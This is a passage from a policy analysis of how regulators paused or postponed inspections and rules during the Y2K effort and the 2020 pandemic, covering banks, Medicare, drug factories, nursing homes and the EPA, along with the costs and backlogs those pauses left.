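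Other relief covered specific tasks. Banks that merged between July 1998 and March 2000 could keep their computer systems separate until 1 March 2001, according to American Banker's *Regulatory Roundup*, so they did not have to combine them just before the date change.

Regulators extended at least one deadline further than the shortage of programmers required. They had given banks until 30 June 1999 to make the manual changes in a set of new guidelines, and until 31 December 2000 to make the computer changes. American Banker's *Open for Comment* reported that after the industry complained, they moved the manual deadline to 31 December 2000 as well. The original dates were better, because loan officers can learn a new manual procedure while taking up little of the programmers' time.

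### Medicare's postponed payment changes

The most expensive postponement may have been in health care. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older and disabled Americans, then covered about 37 million people. The Health Care Financing Administration (HCFA), which ran Medicare, had to program the new methods of paying hospitals, home-care agencies and others that the Balanced Budget Act of 1997 required.

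On 16 July 1998 HCFA's head, Nancy-Ann DeParle, told Congress that some planned changes might have to wait for Year 2000 repairs, according to Relias Media's *HCFA may delay outpatient PPS* (1998). The agency and its contractors faced 50 million lines of code, up from an earlier estimate of 20 million. The article reported that HCFA wanted to delay several changes from 1 January 2000 to at least 1 April, including increases in doctors' fees and the new payment systems for outpatient hospital care and home care.

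The outpatient system started later still. HCFA (2000) had promised it for 1 July 2000, but in June it moved the start to 1 August because it had missed some milestones and many hospitals did not seem ready. The rollover to 2000 was by then five months past. Clearing the backlog of postponed work took longer than the emergency, and a new start date of 1 April had not allowed for that.

HCFA's figures give only a rough idea of the cost. It estimated that the outpatient rule would raise Medicare's payments by $600 million in calendar year 2000, according to GAO's *Medicare Program; Prospective Payment System for Hospital Outpatient Services* (2000). If that estimate assumed a 1 July start, it comes to $100 million a month, so the last month of delay alone would have saved the budget about that much and cost hospitals the same amount. Other parts of the Act were meant to cut spending, so delaying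 those would have cost the budget money. Background material for a U.S. House hearing credited the new payment methods with keeping Medicare's trust funds solvent for a decade. These figures don't show what patients paid, but they do show that a freeze can be costly when people are waiting for the postponed rule.

### Ordinary examinations that fell behind

The FDIC told Congress that Year 2000 was its "number one safety-and-soundness priority". The FDIC Office of Inspector General's *Analysis of Division of Supervision's 1999 Examination Workload* (1999) counted 297 overdue statutory examinations at the end of 1998. Of these, 207 were the FDIC's own responsibility and 67 belonged to state agencies, while pending mergers and sales accounted for the other 23. The auditors began their review because Year 2000 work was growing while the workforce shrank, but they did not say that either had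 caused the backlog.

They estimated how the FDIC's examiners would spend 1999:

| Work | Hours | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Statutory examinations, including overdue ones | 1,494,000 | 66% |
| Year 2000 work | 255,000 | 11% |
| Other duties, such as special activities and investigations | 374,000 | 16% |
| Examinations promised to state agencies | 90,000 | 4% |
| Spare | 65,000 | 3% |

Examiners spent 154,000 hours on Year 2000 work in the first quarter, about 27% of one quarter's capacity. They spent much less afterwards, so the yearly share understates the peak workload.

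The 207 overdue examinations amounted to about one month of the FDIC's normal load. At an average of roughly 570 hours each, they would take about 118,000 hours. The FDIC found time partly by halving examiners' training, from 160 hours a year to 80. Across 1,573 field examiners, that cut comes to about 126,000 hours, slightly more than the backlog required. The FDIC also gave lower priority to the examinations it had promised to state agencies, though the auditors thought it could do those as well.

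In August 1999 the auditors judged that the FDIC was on track to catch up. Its target was somewhat lenient, since examinations still in progress at the end of the year counted toward it. More worryingly, headquarters did not know how many examinations were due in 1999, so the auditors had to ask each of the eight regional offices. Headquarters had a quarterly list of overdue examinations, but without the number due it could not tell how well it was keeping up. The FDIC agreed to start reporting the number of examinations planned and started each quarter.

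Cutting training leaves a supervisor with less expertise for the next new subject, and in 1999 Internet banking had already arrived. By February, at least 3,610 institutions, about 17% of the total, offered some form of it. The number with websites where customers could make transactions had almost tripled in 11 months.

In GAO's *Electronic Banking* (1999), regulators said they had carried out few examinations of Internet banking partly because the Year 2000 date problem had taken up their examiners. They also said that the business was new and that few examiners had the right skills. GAO reviewed 81 examinations that covered online banking and found that 36 of the institutions had not taken all the recommended precautions, including 26 that had no proper policies and procedures for it. None had reported a loss or a security breach, and the 81 were not a representative sample, so these results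 show gaps in banks' controls but don't show that the delay caused harm.

Some regulators fell further behind than others. The National Credit Union Administration (NCUA), which supervised about 11,000 credit unions, had examined no Internet banking and had no procedures for doing so. The FDIC had records of 391 online-banking examinations by April 1999, despite its own Year 2000 programme. The NCUA said it lacked expertise as well as time, which probably explains much of the difference.

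In March 1998 Congress gave the NCUA the power to examine companies that provided computer services to credit unions, but only until the end of 2001, because lawmakers were thinking mainly of the date problem. Many credit unions also relied on such companies for Internet banking, and a single company served about half of those that offered it. GAO warned that the NCUA would lose its authority over these companies just as Internet banking was growing. A temporary emergency power needs a review before it expires, in case it has become useful for something else.

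### The banks that failed

On 1 September 1999 the OCC closed the First National Bank of Keystone, in West Virginia, after examiners could not verify $515 million of the loans on its books. By 2004 the estimated loss to the deposit insurance fund was $651 million. The official reviews do not attribute the failure to Year 2000 work, although the bank closed four months before the date change.

The Treasury Office of Inspector General's *Safety, Soundness, and Accessibility of Financial Services* (2004) summarises reviews of seven failed institutions. It found fraud by managers at Keystone, and criticised the OCC's examiners for not following up warning signs, widening their examinations or verifying what the bank told them. The report does not list Year 2000 work among the supervisory weaknesses. It does list a lack of examiners or experience at Superior Bank, an Illinois savings institution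 that failed in July 2001, but does not connect this to the date problem.

The OCC had examined Keystone. According to American Banker's *Treasury*, the inspector general found that examiners may have relied too much on the bank's audited accounts and may have used procedures unsuited to detecting fraud. More hours of the same kind of examination might not have helped.

Rivalry between regulators made matters worse. In February 1998 the FDIC asked to join the OCC's next examination of Keystone, and the OCC refused. It agreed in June but limited the number of FDIC examiners, according to the FDIC Office of Inspector General's *Follow-up Audit of the FDIC's Use of Special Examination Authority* (2002). The Office of Thrift Supervision turned down a similar request about Superior. In the auditors' opinion, the other regulators did not want to overburden banks or be second-guessed. These bank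 failures are therefore weak evidence that the Year 2000 programme did harm.

### Good preparation or an exaggerated threat

When the year 2000 arrived, the banks that the FDIC supervised had only minor problems, which they quickly corrected. The FDIC had spent more than $105 million on its own systems and on supervision. Its Office of Inspector General credited this effort for the lack of serious problems, but the office was not a neutral judge, because it had spent over 2,200 staff days advising on the programme. One would also expect few problems if the threat had been small from the start.

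In September 1998 GAO noted reports that many countries and their financial institutions were behind schedule. Sceptics point out that countries that prepared late and spent little also had no widespread failures. This is a good reason to doubt the most alarming predictions, but it is weaker evidence that repairs were unnecessary. Countries that started late still had time to fix their most important systems, and those with fewer computers had less to fix. Many could also install software that its makers had already corrected for American customers.

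The date fault was real. The FDIC had to repair some of its more than 800 internal applications, and the inspector general, independently testing a selection of them, found date errors that still needed correction. Nobody can say how much trouble such errors would have caused if banks had left them alone. Some would have produced an obviously wrong date on a statement, while others might have stopped payments for days.

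Even if banks needed to make repairs, they may not have needed three rounds of examinations, since they had their own strong reasons to keep their systems running. Examiners probably helped most at banks that were late or had not understood the problem, and least on a third visit to a bank that had finished testing. Comparing how fast poorly rated banks caught up after a visit would give better evidence of the examinations' effect than the calm of January 2000.

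Some benefits did not depend on the size of the threat. Many banks had only limited plans for coping with a computer failure before the regulators demanded better ones. The FDIC itself gained its first comprehensive plan for operating in an emergency, as well as accurate lists of its hardware and software.

### A known date and an open-ended threat

A fixed date makes relief much easier to design. The FFIEC could work backwards from it to set deadlines for each phase, and the Fed and the SEC could end their freezes three months after it. The FDIC could cut training for a year because it knew when the extra work would end. Unprepared banks could not ask for more time, so regulators avoided the usual argument over remediation deadlines and instead had to decide what else could wait.

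Unlike the Year 2000 problem, AI-assisted attacks have no fixed date, and the ECB expects the change in the threat to be long-term. Supervisors who cut training or postpone inspections to deal with it therefore cannot count on a quiet period to catch up. A freeze on system changes would also be the wrong remedy. The date fault stayed the same while programmers worked on it, so a system that had passed its tests was safest left alone. Attackers keep finding new flaws, which stay open if a bank stops changing its software.

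The Year 2000 problem did not end completely in 2000. A program that uses windowing with a dividing line at 50 will read 2050 as 1950. The FDIC Office of Inspector General advised the agency to record which of its programs used windowing and when each would stop working.

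## Relief for banks in the 2020 pandemic

In March 2020 bank supervisors didn't know how long the pandemic would last, so they couldn't plan backwards from an end date as they had before 2000. Bank staff were starting to work from home, customers were asking to postpone loan payments, and examiners could no longer travel safely. Between 12 and 24 March the Fed, the ECB, the Bank of England and the European Banking Authority (EBA), which coordinates bank supervision in the European Union, all postponed checks on banks.

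| Relief | Announced | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Fed: fewer examinations | 24 March 2020 | Examinations resumed on 15 June 2020 |
| Fed: more time to correct findings | 24 March 2020 | One extension of 90 days |
| ECB: more time to correct findings | 20 March 2020 | Six months, not renewed for most banks |
| Bank of England: annual stress test cancelled | 20 March 2020 | New test in January 2021 |
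| Bank of England: liquidity exercise paused | 20 March 2020 | Never restarted |
| EBA: EU-wide stress test postponed | 12 March 2020 | Results on 30 July 2021 |
| Fed: looser leverage ratio | 1 April 2020 | Expired on 31 March 2021 |

### The Fed's 83-day pause

The Federal Reserve (2020) said it would generally stop all regular examinations of banks with less than $100 billion in assets, except for urgent work and examinations critical to a bank's safety or its customers, such as those of banks with poor ratings. It would defer "a significant portion" of planned examinations at larger banks, weighing the burden on the bank against what examiners would learn. Any examination that went ahead would be off-site.

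Continuing to examine poorly rated banks was good triage, since information about weak banks goes out of date fastest. But the exception depended partly on ratings from before the pandemic. A bank that had deteriorated since its last examination could keep its good rating and miss the next examination, unless the Fed noticed the trouble in other ways.

The Fed also added 90 days to the remediation deadline for every existing finding, unless it told a bank that a faster repair would reduce a heightened risk or help consumers. A progress report due in 30 days was now due in 120. Because the extension was automatic, the Fed and the banks avoided thousands of requests and replies. However, it also covered repairs that the pandemic had not made harder, and examiners had to identify the findings that needed faster repair while they had less contact with the banks.

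The Fed set no end date for the pause, but it promised to reassess its approach in the last week of April. A review is weaker than an automatic end date, because it can pass without a decision. On 15 June the Federal Reserve (2020) resumed examinations at all banks, explaining that banks had had time to adapt and put contingency plans in place. The Atlanta Fed (2020) told its banks that examinations would return "in a measured manner". The pandemic was far from over, so the Fed in effect ended the pause once banks could cope with examinations again.

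The Fed's pause in examinations lasted 83 days. Some examinations continued, so the backlog was smaller than it would have been after a complete stop. But with little spare capacity, the Fed would still have needed much longer than 83 days to clear it.

### The ECB's six months

On 12 March the ECB (2020) said it would consider rescheduling inspections and extending deadlines for individual banks. Eight days later it replaced part of this case-by-case approach with general rules. The ECB (2020) gave banks six more months to correct weaknesses found in on-site inspections and in reviews of their risk models. It also delayed by six months its new decisions, its follow-up letters and its checks on whether banks had met certain demands from their annual assessments. Earlier decisions remained valid.

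By delaying its letters, the ECB gave banks relief even where no deadline existed yet. Suppose inspectors had finished their work at a bank in February and the ECB had planned to send its letter in April. The bank would instead receive the letter in October, and would not learn its deadline for fixing the problems until then. Its managers would probably know most of the findings from talking to the inspectors, but they would have less reason to act on them quickly. A bank could ask the ECB for an earlier decision if it thought this would help, for example because it wanted approval for a new risk model.

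In July the ECB (2020) announced that it would not extend these measures, because banks had continued to operate well. This gave most banks about two months' notice. But banks with many bad loans received another six months to submit their plans for reducing them. The plans required reliable forecasts of how many borrowers would default, which nobody had in summer 2020. This extension was better targeted than the general one in March, since waiting would improve the plans.

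The ECB withdrew its relief on capital much more slowly. It promised to let banks operate with smaller capital buffers until at least the end of 2022. The difference makes sense because a bank may lend less if it has to rebuild its capital quickly, while answering an inspector's letter mainly takes staff time.

### Time, data and lending

Supervisors wanted to give managers time to keep their banks running and help borrowers. Instead of conducting most examinations, the Fed's staff monitored banks' liquidity (their ability to meet withdrawals), capital and loan quality, and kept in touch with managers. The Fed still required large banks to submit their capital plans by 6 April. The ECB (2020) let banks deliver most of the data due between March and May a month late, but wanted the main liquidity figures on time. Putting liquidity first was sensible because a bank can run out of cash within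 days, while losses on loans usually build up over months.

But banks' figures were also harder to interpret than usual. Governments had allowed many borrowers to postpone payments, and the ECB gave banks more flexibility in deciding when such a borrower was unlikely to repay. This kept banks from treating viable customers as failures, but missed payments became a less useful early warning just as supervisors were relying more on data.

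The Bank of England (2020) went further and paused outside reviews of whether banks' regulatory returns were reliable. The reviews took up staff time, but errors in the returns would do more harm while supervisors were visiting banks less often. The Bank could instead have saved time by limiting the reviews to the few figures it was watching most closely.

Postponing examinations probably did little for lending directly. Supervisors helped more by letting banks use capital they would normally have had to keep in reserve. The ECB estimated that its measures freed about €120 billion, which banks could use to absorb losses or to support up to €1.8 trillion of loans. Global regulators also deferred the last Basel III capital rules by a year. The main test of an examination pause is therefore whether it saved time that banks needed, but the supervisors published no estimate of the hours saved.

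### Replacing the stress tests

A stress test estimates how much capital banks would have left after a severe recession. Large banks have to calculate losses across all their loans and investments, which takes a lot of work. In 2020, the Bank of England cancelled its test of eight lenders, the first cancellation since the tests began in 2014, according to Forvis Mazars' *2021 Stress testing the UK banking system* (2021). The Bank pointed out that these lenders had passed a harsh test in 2019.

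In May the Bank of England published a "desktop" test in place of the cancelled one, with its own staff making the estimates. CRISIL's *Bank of England's 2020 desktop stress test and financial stability results* (2020) reports that banks' main capital ratio, their highest-quality capital as a share of risk-weighted assets, would fall from 14.8% to 11% by the second year. The desktop test was more relevant than the cancelled test would have been, because its scenario was based on the actual pandemic, and it took up much less of the banks' time.

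The EBA (2020) moved its EU-wide stress test to 2021 and offered to publish extra data on banks' loans and other exposures. The data could show banks' current condition but not how they would fare if the economy worsened. The ECB (2020) filled much of that gap in July with its own analysis. It estimated that banks' capital ratio would fall by 1.9 percentage points to 12.6% in its central scenario, and by 5.7 points to 8.8% in a severe one.

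The EBA completed its own test a year later, and its worst case showed a fall of 4.85 points, from 15% to just above 10%, according to Agence Europe's *European banks show good resilience despite pandemic*. The two exercises covered different banks and scenarios, so the figures do not show which was more accurate. But the quick analysis was clearly more than a formality to reassure people. Its main weakness was that the ECB published only aggregate results, so investors could not tell which banks were most at risk. The later test showed that losses varied considerably between banks.

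The Fed kept its 2020 stress test and added three pandemic scenarios (ABA Banking Journal, 2020). It then required large banks to stop share buybacks in the third quarter, limited their dividends and told them to submit new capital plans, according to RegReport's *Fed share repurchases prohibited dividend payments capped at big banks for Q3* (2020). The Fed could thus skip many routine examinations and still demand more of banks where the pandemic had increased risk.

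The Bank of England had also paused, "until further notice", an exercise on how banks would cope with a severe shortage of cash. It later decided not to restart the exercise, saying that the work already done had been useful in the pandemic, according to Mondo Visione's *The Bank of England will not be restarting the 2019 liquidity biennial*. Unlike the annual stress test, this separate project had no next round and so no natural date to return. A supervisor that pauses such a project should set a date for deciding whether to finish it.

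### The leverage ratio and its sunset

The clearest sunset of 2020 was in a capital rule. The supplementary leverage ratio applies to the largest US banks and limits how much they can grow without adding capital:

supplementary leverage ratio = tier 1 capital ÷ total leverage exposure

Tier 1 capital is mostly shareholders' money and retained profits, which can absorb losses. Total leverage exposure is the bank's assets plus certain commitments outside its balance sheet. The minimum ratio of Tier 1 capital to total leverage exposure is 3%. In 2020, the American banks most important to the global financial system had to stay above 5% to avoid limits on dividends and some bonuses.

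The leverage ratio does not adjust for risk, so it falls when customers deposit cash, even if the bank keeps the money at the Fed as reserves. In spring 2020 deposits were rising fast, and the Fed was creating more reserves by buying bonds. Large banks also said the ratio made it harder for them to trade Treasuries, the US government's bonds. The Federal Reserve (2020) therefore excluded Treasuries and reserves from total leverage exposure, the ratio's denominator, until 31 March 2021.

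Suppose a bank has $55 billion of tier 1 capital and an exposure of $1,000 billion, including $100 billion of Treasuries. Customers then deposit $150 billion, which the bank keeps at the Fed.

| Situation | Calculation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Before the deposits | 55 ÷ 1,000 | 5.5% |
| After the deposits, old rule | 55 ÷ 1,150 | 4.8% |
| After the deposits, with the exclusion | 55 ÷ 900 | 6.1% |

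Under the old rule, the bank would need another $2.5 billion of capital to get back to 5%, or would have to refuse some of the deposits. The exclusion solves this problem and also lets the bank make more ordinary loans. Before the deposits arrived, it had room for another $100 billion of these loans at a 5% ratio. It now has room for $200 billion with the same capital.

Other capital rules limited the relief, including a simpler leverage ratio that still counted Treasuries and reserves. The Fed estimated that excluding these assets from the supplementary leverage ratio would cut the capital needed to meet that ratio by about $76 billion, but would cut banks' overall capital requirements by only $17 billion, presumably because banks still had to meet the other rules. The Fed intended the relief to support lending and trading, not larger payments to shareholders.

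In June 2020 Senators Elizabeth Warren and Sherrod Brown objected to the relief, and senior officials at the Fed and the FDIC replied that it would expire on schedule, according to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2021). Banks still lobbied for an extension. SIFMA (2021), a trade group for securities firms, wrote to the Fed in February 2021 with two other industry groups. Their best argument was that the reason for the relief remained, because the Fed's balance sheet had grown 85% since the end of 2019 and was still expanding. But they conceded that none of SIFMA's members would fall short if the relief ended.

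Other evidence suggested that ending the relief would do little harm. Schroeder (2021), in *U.S. Fed's Powell faces political test on bank capital relief*, reported that Zoltan Pozsar, an analyst at Credit Suisse, thought banks' subsidiaries held most of the exempt assets. Regulators had offered the subsidiaries a separate, optional exemption, but most had declined it because of its conditions. On 19 March the Federal Reserve (2021) confirmed that the relief would expire, since the Treasury market had stabilised. It promised to seek public comment on permanent changes to the ratio.

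The expiration date helped end the relief because the Fed had to act to extend it, which left banks to make the case for keeping it. The date also separated the emergency in the Treasury market from the longer argument over whether the ratio was well designed. Other reasons the relief ended on schedule were that banks could manage without it and that Jerome Powell, who needed the Senate's support for a second term as Fed chair, faced strong opposition from Democrats to an extension. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later suggested exempting Treasuries again, according to American Banker's *Warren slams push to revise supplementary leverage ratio*.

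### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), which served technology companies and their investors, failed on 10 March 2023. It had invested customers' deposits in long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. On 9 March customers withdrew more than $40 billion, and managers expected them to withdraw over $100 billion the next day.

The *Executive Summary* (2023) of the Federal Reserve's review of SVB's failure gives four main causes. SVB's managers did not control its risks, supervisors underestimated how vulnerable it was, and they were too slow to make it fix the problems they found. The fourth cause was a combination of looser rules and less assertive supervision, which the pandemic had "amplified". The consultancy FedFin (2023) quotes the review as saying that the root cause of the supervisory shortcomings was hard to establish, especially given the pandemic's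 effect on remote supervision in 2020 and 2021.

The 2020 pause applied to SVB, which then had less than $100 billion in assets and a satisfactory rating. But a missed examination does not explain why supervisors failed to act. In 2020, 2021 and 2022, examiners noted weaknesses in how SVB managed interest-rate risk. They passed these on as advice and did not issue a formal finding until November 2022. SVB had been breaching its own limits for this risk on and off since 2017.

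The 90-day extension doesn't explain much about Silicon Valley Bank either. Examiners issued the bank six findings on liquidity in November 2021 and three on governance in May 2022, long after the extension had ended. It had 31 open findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks had.

The Fed's handling of SVB's growth caused much longer delays. The bank tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 and in February 2021 moved into the Fed's group for banks with more than $100 billion in assets. A new team of 20 people replaced one of about eight and needed time to learn about the bank. The Fed also postponed SVB's first ratings under the stricter system by six months, to August 2022. Supervisors then spent more than seven months preparing an agreement that would have required SVB to fix its main weaknesses, and the bank failed before they delivered it.

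*Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023), by the Federal Reserve's Office of Inspector General, its internal watchdog, supports this account. It found that supervision had not kept up with SVB's growth, that the Fed had badly handled the bank's move between supervisory groups, and that examiners should have looked more closely at interest-rate risk. None of these findings concerns the pause.

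The pause may have had a subtler effect on examiners' attitudes. According to JD Supra's *FRB, FDIC and GAO Release Reports*, the review said that supervisory policy had emphasised reducing the burden on banks and had required examiners to produce more evidence, which made them slower to act and reluctant to escalate problems. In March 2020 the Fed again told examiners to minimise the burden on banks, which may have reinforced this reluctance. But attitudes are hard to measure, and bankregblog, in *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, called the review's conclusions on this subject its "most nebulous". Michael Barr, who commissioned the review as the Fed's head of supervision, also had an interest in criticising a policy he had inherited.

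Others thought examiners had spent their time on the wrong subjects. Testimony published by the House Oversight Committee (2023) compared examiners' work to management consulting and argued that they should concentrate on core financial risks. The Federal Reserve noted that supervisors had done substantial work at SVB on subjects such as information technology. Federal supervisors had adopted much of the critics' view by autumn 2025, a few months before Mythos Preview made computer security more urgent.

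On this evidence, the 2020 pause played at most a small part in SVB's failure. The pandemic probably did more harm by causing SVB's deposits to grow rapidly while interest rates were exceptionally low. But SVB's case alone is not enough to estimate the average effect of the pause. A better test would compare banks due for an examination between March and June 2020 with similar banks examined just before then.

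### What examiners can do from a distance

Remote examination lasted much longer than the pause. In June 2020 the Fed said it would conduct even full examinations off-site until conditions improved. It therefore treated remote work as a way to carry out an ordinary examination rather than as a narrower substitute.

Remote examination was reasonable for much of the work, because examiners can read loan files, risk reports and board minutes anywhere. SVB's most dangerous weaknesses were visible in such documents. Its reports showed that it was breaching its interest-rate limits, and its accounts showed how heavily it relied on large, uninsured deposits. In November 2021, when the examination was probably still remote, the new team found serious problems with how SVB managed its liquidity. The longer delays came afterwards, while supervisors gathered more evidence and sought agreement.

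Examiners working remotely find it harder to judge whether bank staff follow the procedures they describe. An examiner in the building can stop at a junior employee's desk and ask how a task is really done. On a video call, managers have more control over who attends and which documents they share. This control matters most at a bank that is hiding something, though examiners can still check the bank's records with outsiders, such as the company that collects payments on its loans.

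A supervisory team that has visited a bank for years can often tell from a call that something has changed. SVB's new team started in March 2021 and had to learn about a rapidly growing bank, probably with few visits. When travel is limited, supervisors should first visit fast-growing banks with new supervisory teams, even those with good ratings.

Remote examinations protected people from infection and saved travel time, but bank staff still had to gather documents and answer questions. Remote examinations would therefore have helped little in May 2026, when the banks' engineers could meet examiners safely but were busy repairing software.

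## Paused inspections of drug plants, nursing homes and polluters in 2020

Bank examiners could do much of their work from home in 2020 because they mostly study documents. But an inspector in a drug factory or nursing home has to see in person whether a filling line is clean or staff change their gloves. In March 2020, two US agencies stopped most such visits, and a third excused polluters from much of their own monitoring. Government auditors later counted many of the missed checks, so these pauses are easier to judge than the ones at banks.

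### Drug factories

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees more than 4,000 factories that make medicines for the American market, over half of them abroad. According to GAO's *Drug Safety* (2024), the FDA carries out three main kinds of inspection. Preapproval inspections come before a new drug goes on sale, and for-cause inspections follow complaints or other signs of trouble. Surveillance inspections are the closest to scheduled checks because they need no sign of trouble. They have no fixed cycle, however, and the FDA chooses the factories each year by estimated risk.

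In March 2020 the FDA paused domestic and foreign inspections to protect its employees, according to Crowell & Moring's *GAO Calls on FDA to Prepare to Resume Inspections of Drug Manufacturers*. It continued only those it considered "mission-critical", mostly for-cause and preapproval inspections. Between March and 1 October it made three foreign inspections, compared with more than 600 in the same months of each of the two previous years, according to Packaging World's *GAO Makes Recommendations to Improve FDA Foreign Inspection Program*. Domestic inspections returned to normal in July 2021, about 16 months after the pause began, and foreign ones began to do so in March 2022, after two years.

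| Fiscal year (from October) | Foreign inspections | Domestic inspections | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 977 | 694 | 1,671 |
| 2020 | 374 | 376 | 750 |
| 2021 | 59 | 306 | 365 |
| 2022 | 276 | 487 | 763 |
| 2023 | 621 | 444 | 1,065 |

From 2020 through 2023, the FDA carried out about 3,700 fewer inspections than it would have at its 2019 pace, a shortfall of more than two years' work. It filled a small part of this gap with reports from European regulators, which replaced about 100 FDA inspections in 2019 and almost 200 in 2023.

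The FDA chose fairly well which inspections to keep. In fiscal 2021 it found deficiencies serious enough for regulatory action in 30% of inspections, up from 13% in 2019. It did 78% fewer inspections, but the number that found such deficiencies fell only by about half, from roughly 220 to 110. Even so, the FDA probably missed serious problems at about 100 factories that year.

The pause also hurt some of the companies that went uninspected. In 2021 the FDA said that 48 decisions on drug applications were still delayed because it could not inspect or assess the factories, according to Citeline's *Forty-Eight US FDA Drug Application Decisions Delayed By Pandemic's Deferred Inspections*. A bank can keep operating when its examination is postponed, but a company with a new drug may have nothing to sell until its factory is inspected.

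### Records requests in place of visits

The FDA's main substitute for inspections was to ask factories for their records. Before the pandemic, it had done this instead of a routine inspection at only ten factories, all in places with travel warnings. In fiscal 2021 it reviewed records nearly 600 times to support drug approvals or plan later inspections. Some factories didn't understand what the FDA wanted and sent far too many documents, or the wrong ones.

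GAO reports that a records review of this kind took about as long as an inspection and usually needed the same investigators, so it freed few staff. Investigators also saw less than they would on site. All ten investigators GAO interviewed preferred to visit in person except in limited circumstances, such as a drug application from a factory with a good record.

Video tours could have shown more than documents, but the FDA conducted only nine in three years. The factory controls the camera, and the FDA can't penalise a manager who refuses to point it at a particular machine. During an in-person inspection, the FDA can act if a factory refuses to let an investigator photograph equipment.

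Records requests worked better against a specific, known danger, and they reached more factories than inspections could have in the same time. In 2020 the FDA found that some hand sanitisers contained methanol, which is poisonous. It sent manufacturers about 700 requests to check that they were testing for contaminants, and it could block imports from companies that failed to answer properly. It sent about 170 similar requests after contaminated cough and pain medicines killed more than 300 people outside the United States, mostly young children.

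This method depends on knowing what to ask for. In December 2022 the FDA began investigating infections from contaminated eye drops, which blinded some patients and killed others. Its inspectors found that the factory had not followed procedures to prevent contamination. GAO does not blame the pause, and some non-prescription drugs can legally go on sale before the FDA has inspected the factory. But the case shows why a first inspection is a poor one to postpone, because the FDA has no earlier visit to rely on.

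### Nursing homes and the infection-control survey

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) relies on state agencies to inspect about 15,000 nursing homes. Each home must have a "standard survey", a comprehensive inspection of safety and care, at least every 15 months. In March 2020 CMS suspended these surveys and introduced a narrower one on infection control. On 1 June it told the states to carry out the new survey at every home.

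CMS was right to focus on infection control, since the virus was by far the greatest new danger to residents. But the states started slowly. They visited 31% of homes from 23 March to 30 May, compared with 53% in the same period of 2019, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Onsite Surveys of Nursing Homes During the COVID-19 Pandemic*. Inspectors doing the infection-control surveys found few deficiencies, partly because they covered less and spent less time on site.

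Later evidence makes it hard to believe that the low number of deficiencies meant the homes were well run. HHS Office of Inspector General's *More Than a Thousand Nursing Homes Reached Infection Rates of 75 Percent* (2023) examined the homes with the worst outbreaks of 2020. Surveyors had found no infection-control deficiencies at many of them, according to the Center for Medicare Advocacy, which campaigns for patients. A high rate of infection in the surrounding county did not always lead to an extreme outbreak, so what happened inside the home probably mattered.

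The survey was clearly a poor guide to which homes were in danger, even on the one subject it covered. This does not prove that the surveyors overlooked bad practice, because a home might have followed the rules in June and lapsed by November, and the virus could spread even where staff were careful.

Surveyors also stopped regularly checking everything else. A standard survey covers, for example, whether a home tells families about injuries and handles residents' money properly, according to The Courier's *Data shows nursing home inspection backlog is improving very slowly*. Complaints might have revealed some of these problems, but state officials also reported growing backlogs of complaint surveys. Many relatives who might have noticed neglect could not visit. Nobody seems to have counted the injuries and thefts that standard surveys would have uncovered, so the full harm from the narrower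 check is unknown.

### Why 71% of homes were overdue

CMS let the states resume standard surveys in August 2020, but the backlog still grew. The share of nursing homes that had gone at least 16 months without a standard survey rose from 8% in June 2020 to 71% (10,913 of 15,295) by 31 May 2021, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *States' Backlogs of Standard Surveys of Nursing Homes Grew Substantially* (2021).

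The suspension explains less than half of this backlog. By the end of May 2021, only 29% of homes had received a standard survey since the start of February 2020, 16 months earlier. The states had about 11 months without a suspension in that time, six weeks before it and nine and a half months after it. At the minimum pace of one survey per home every 15 months, they would have surveyed about 73% of homes (11 ÷ 15) and left 27% overdue. On this rough estimate, the slow restart accounts for the other 44 percentage points of the 71% that were overdue.

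The states had good reasons to be slow in the winter of 2020, when infections were high and surveyors lacked protective equipment. But CMS had told them to resume "as soon as they have the resources" and set no date for finishing. The share of homes overdue for inspection ranged from 22% in one state to 96% in another, which suggests that some states could have restarted faster. The HHS Office of Inspector General twice urged CMS to set deadlines for clearing the backlog and say which homes should come first. CMS replied to the first recommendation that it would keep working with the states.

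Many states had little capacity to spare. McKnight's *Hoping for a new survey day* reported that more than half had repeatedly failed to meet survey requirements over four years before the pandemic. CMS continued to restrict surveys intermittently until May 2023, and The Courier later reported that the backlog was still shrinking slowly.

### The EPA's enforcement policy

American pollution law depends heavily on factories to measure and report their own emissions, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) stopped punishing many of those that failed to do so. Susan Parker Bodine, the agency's head of enforcement, set out the policy on 26 March and backdated it to 13 March in *COVID-19 Implications for EPA's Enforcement and Compliance Assurance Program* (Bodine, 2020). She wrote that the EPA did not expect to seek penalties for missed monitoring, testing, training or reporting if it agreed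 that the pandemic was the cause.

A factory that missed a test had to record what had happened and why. If reporting this wasn't practicable, it could keep the record on file until the EPA asked for it. Pollution limits still applied, and the EPA expected public water systems to continue their normal sampling. The agency's staff would focus on acute risks and imminent threats.

Bodine also decided in advance how to handle the backlog. Factories would have to make up missed annual and twice-yearly tests as soon as they could, but generally would not have to make up monitoring due more often than every three months. This was reasonable, because a reading taken in September cannot show what a factory emitted in April, but it meant that the information from the skipped monitoring was lost for good.

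The policy had no end date at first. Environmental groups and nine states sued, and on 29 June Bodine (2020) set an end date of 31 August. She explained that states were lifting their restrictions and that companies needed time to adjust. The policy lasted 172 days, including the backdated period.

In a letter to Congress on 2 April, the EPA (2020) denied that it had given industry "a license to pollute". It argued that companies could not hire contractors who were unable to travel, and that making them keep every worker on site would put people at risk. It said it would still examine each case after the emergency. The EPA had issued at least 41 separate enforcement decisions after Hurricanes Katrina and Rita, which hit five states, and it argued that doing the same for all 50 would have overwhelmed its staff.

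That is a good argument for a general rule, but not for letting companies miss reports without sending the EPA an explanation. A one-page notice from each factory would have taken little time and shown the EPA where it lacked pollution data. In March and April, 325 facilities told the agency that they could not submit their water-quality reports, while more than 16,500 simply failed to submit them, according to Grist's *The EPA cut back enforcement during COVID*. Many facilities miss these reports in ordinary years too, but this number was the fourth highest in 20 years. Bodine told lawmakers in June that only about 300 of more than 49,600 facilities had missed reports because of the pandemic, JD Supra reported. Without notices, outsiders couldn't tell why the others had not reported.

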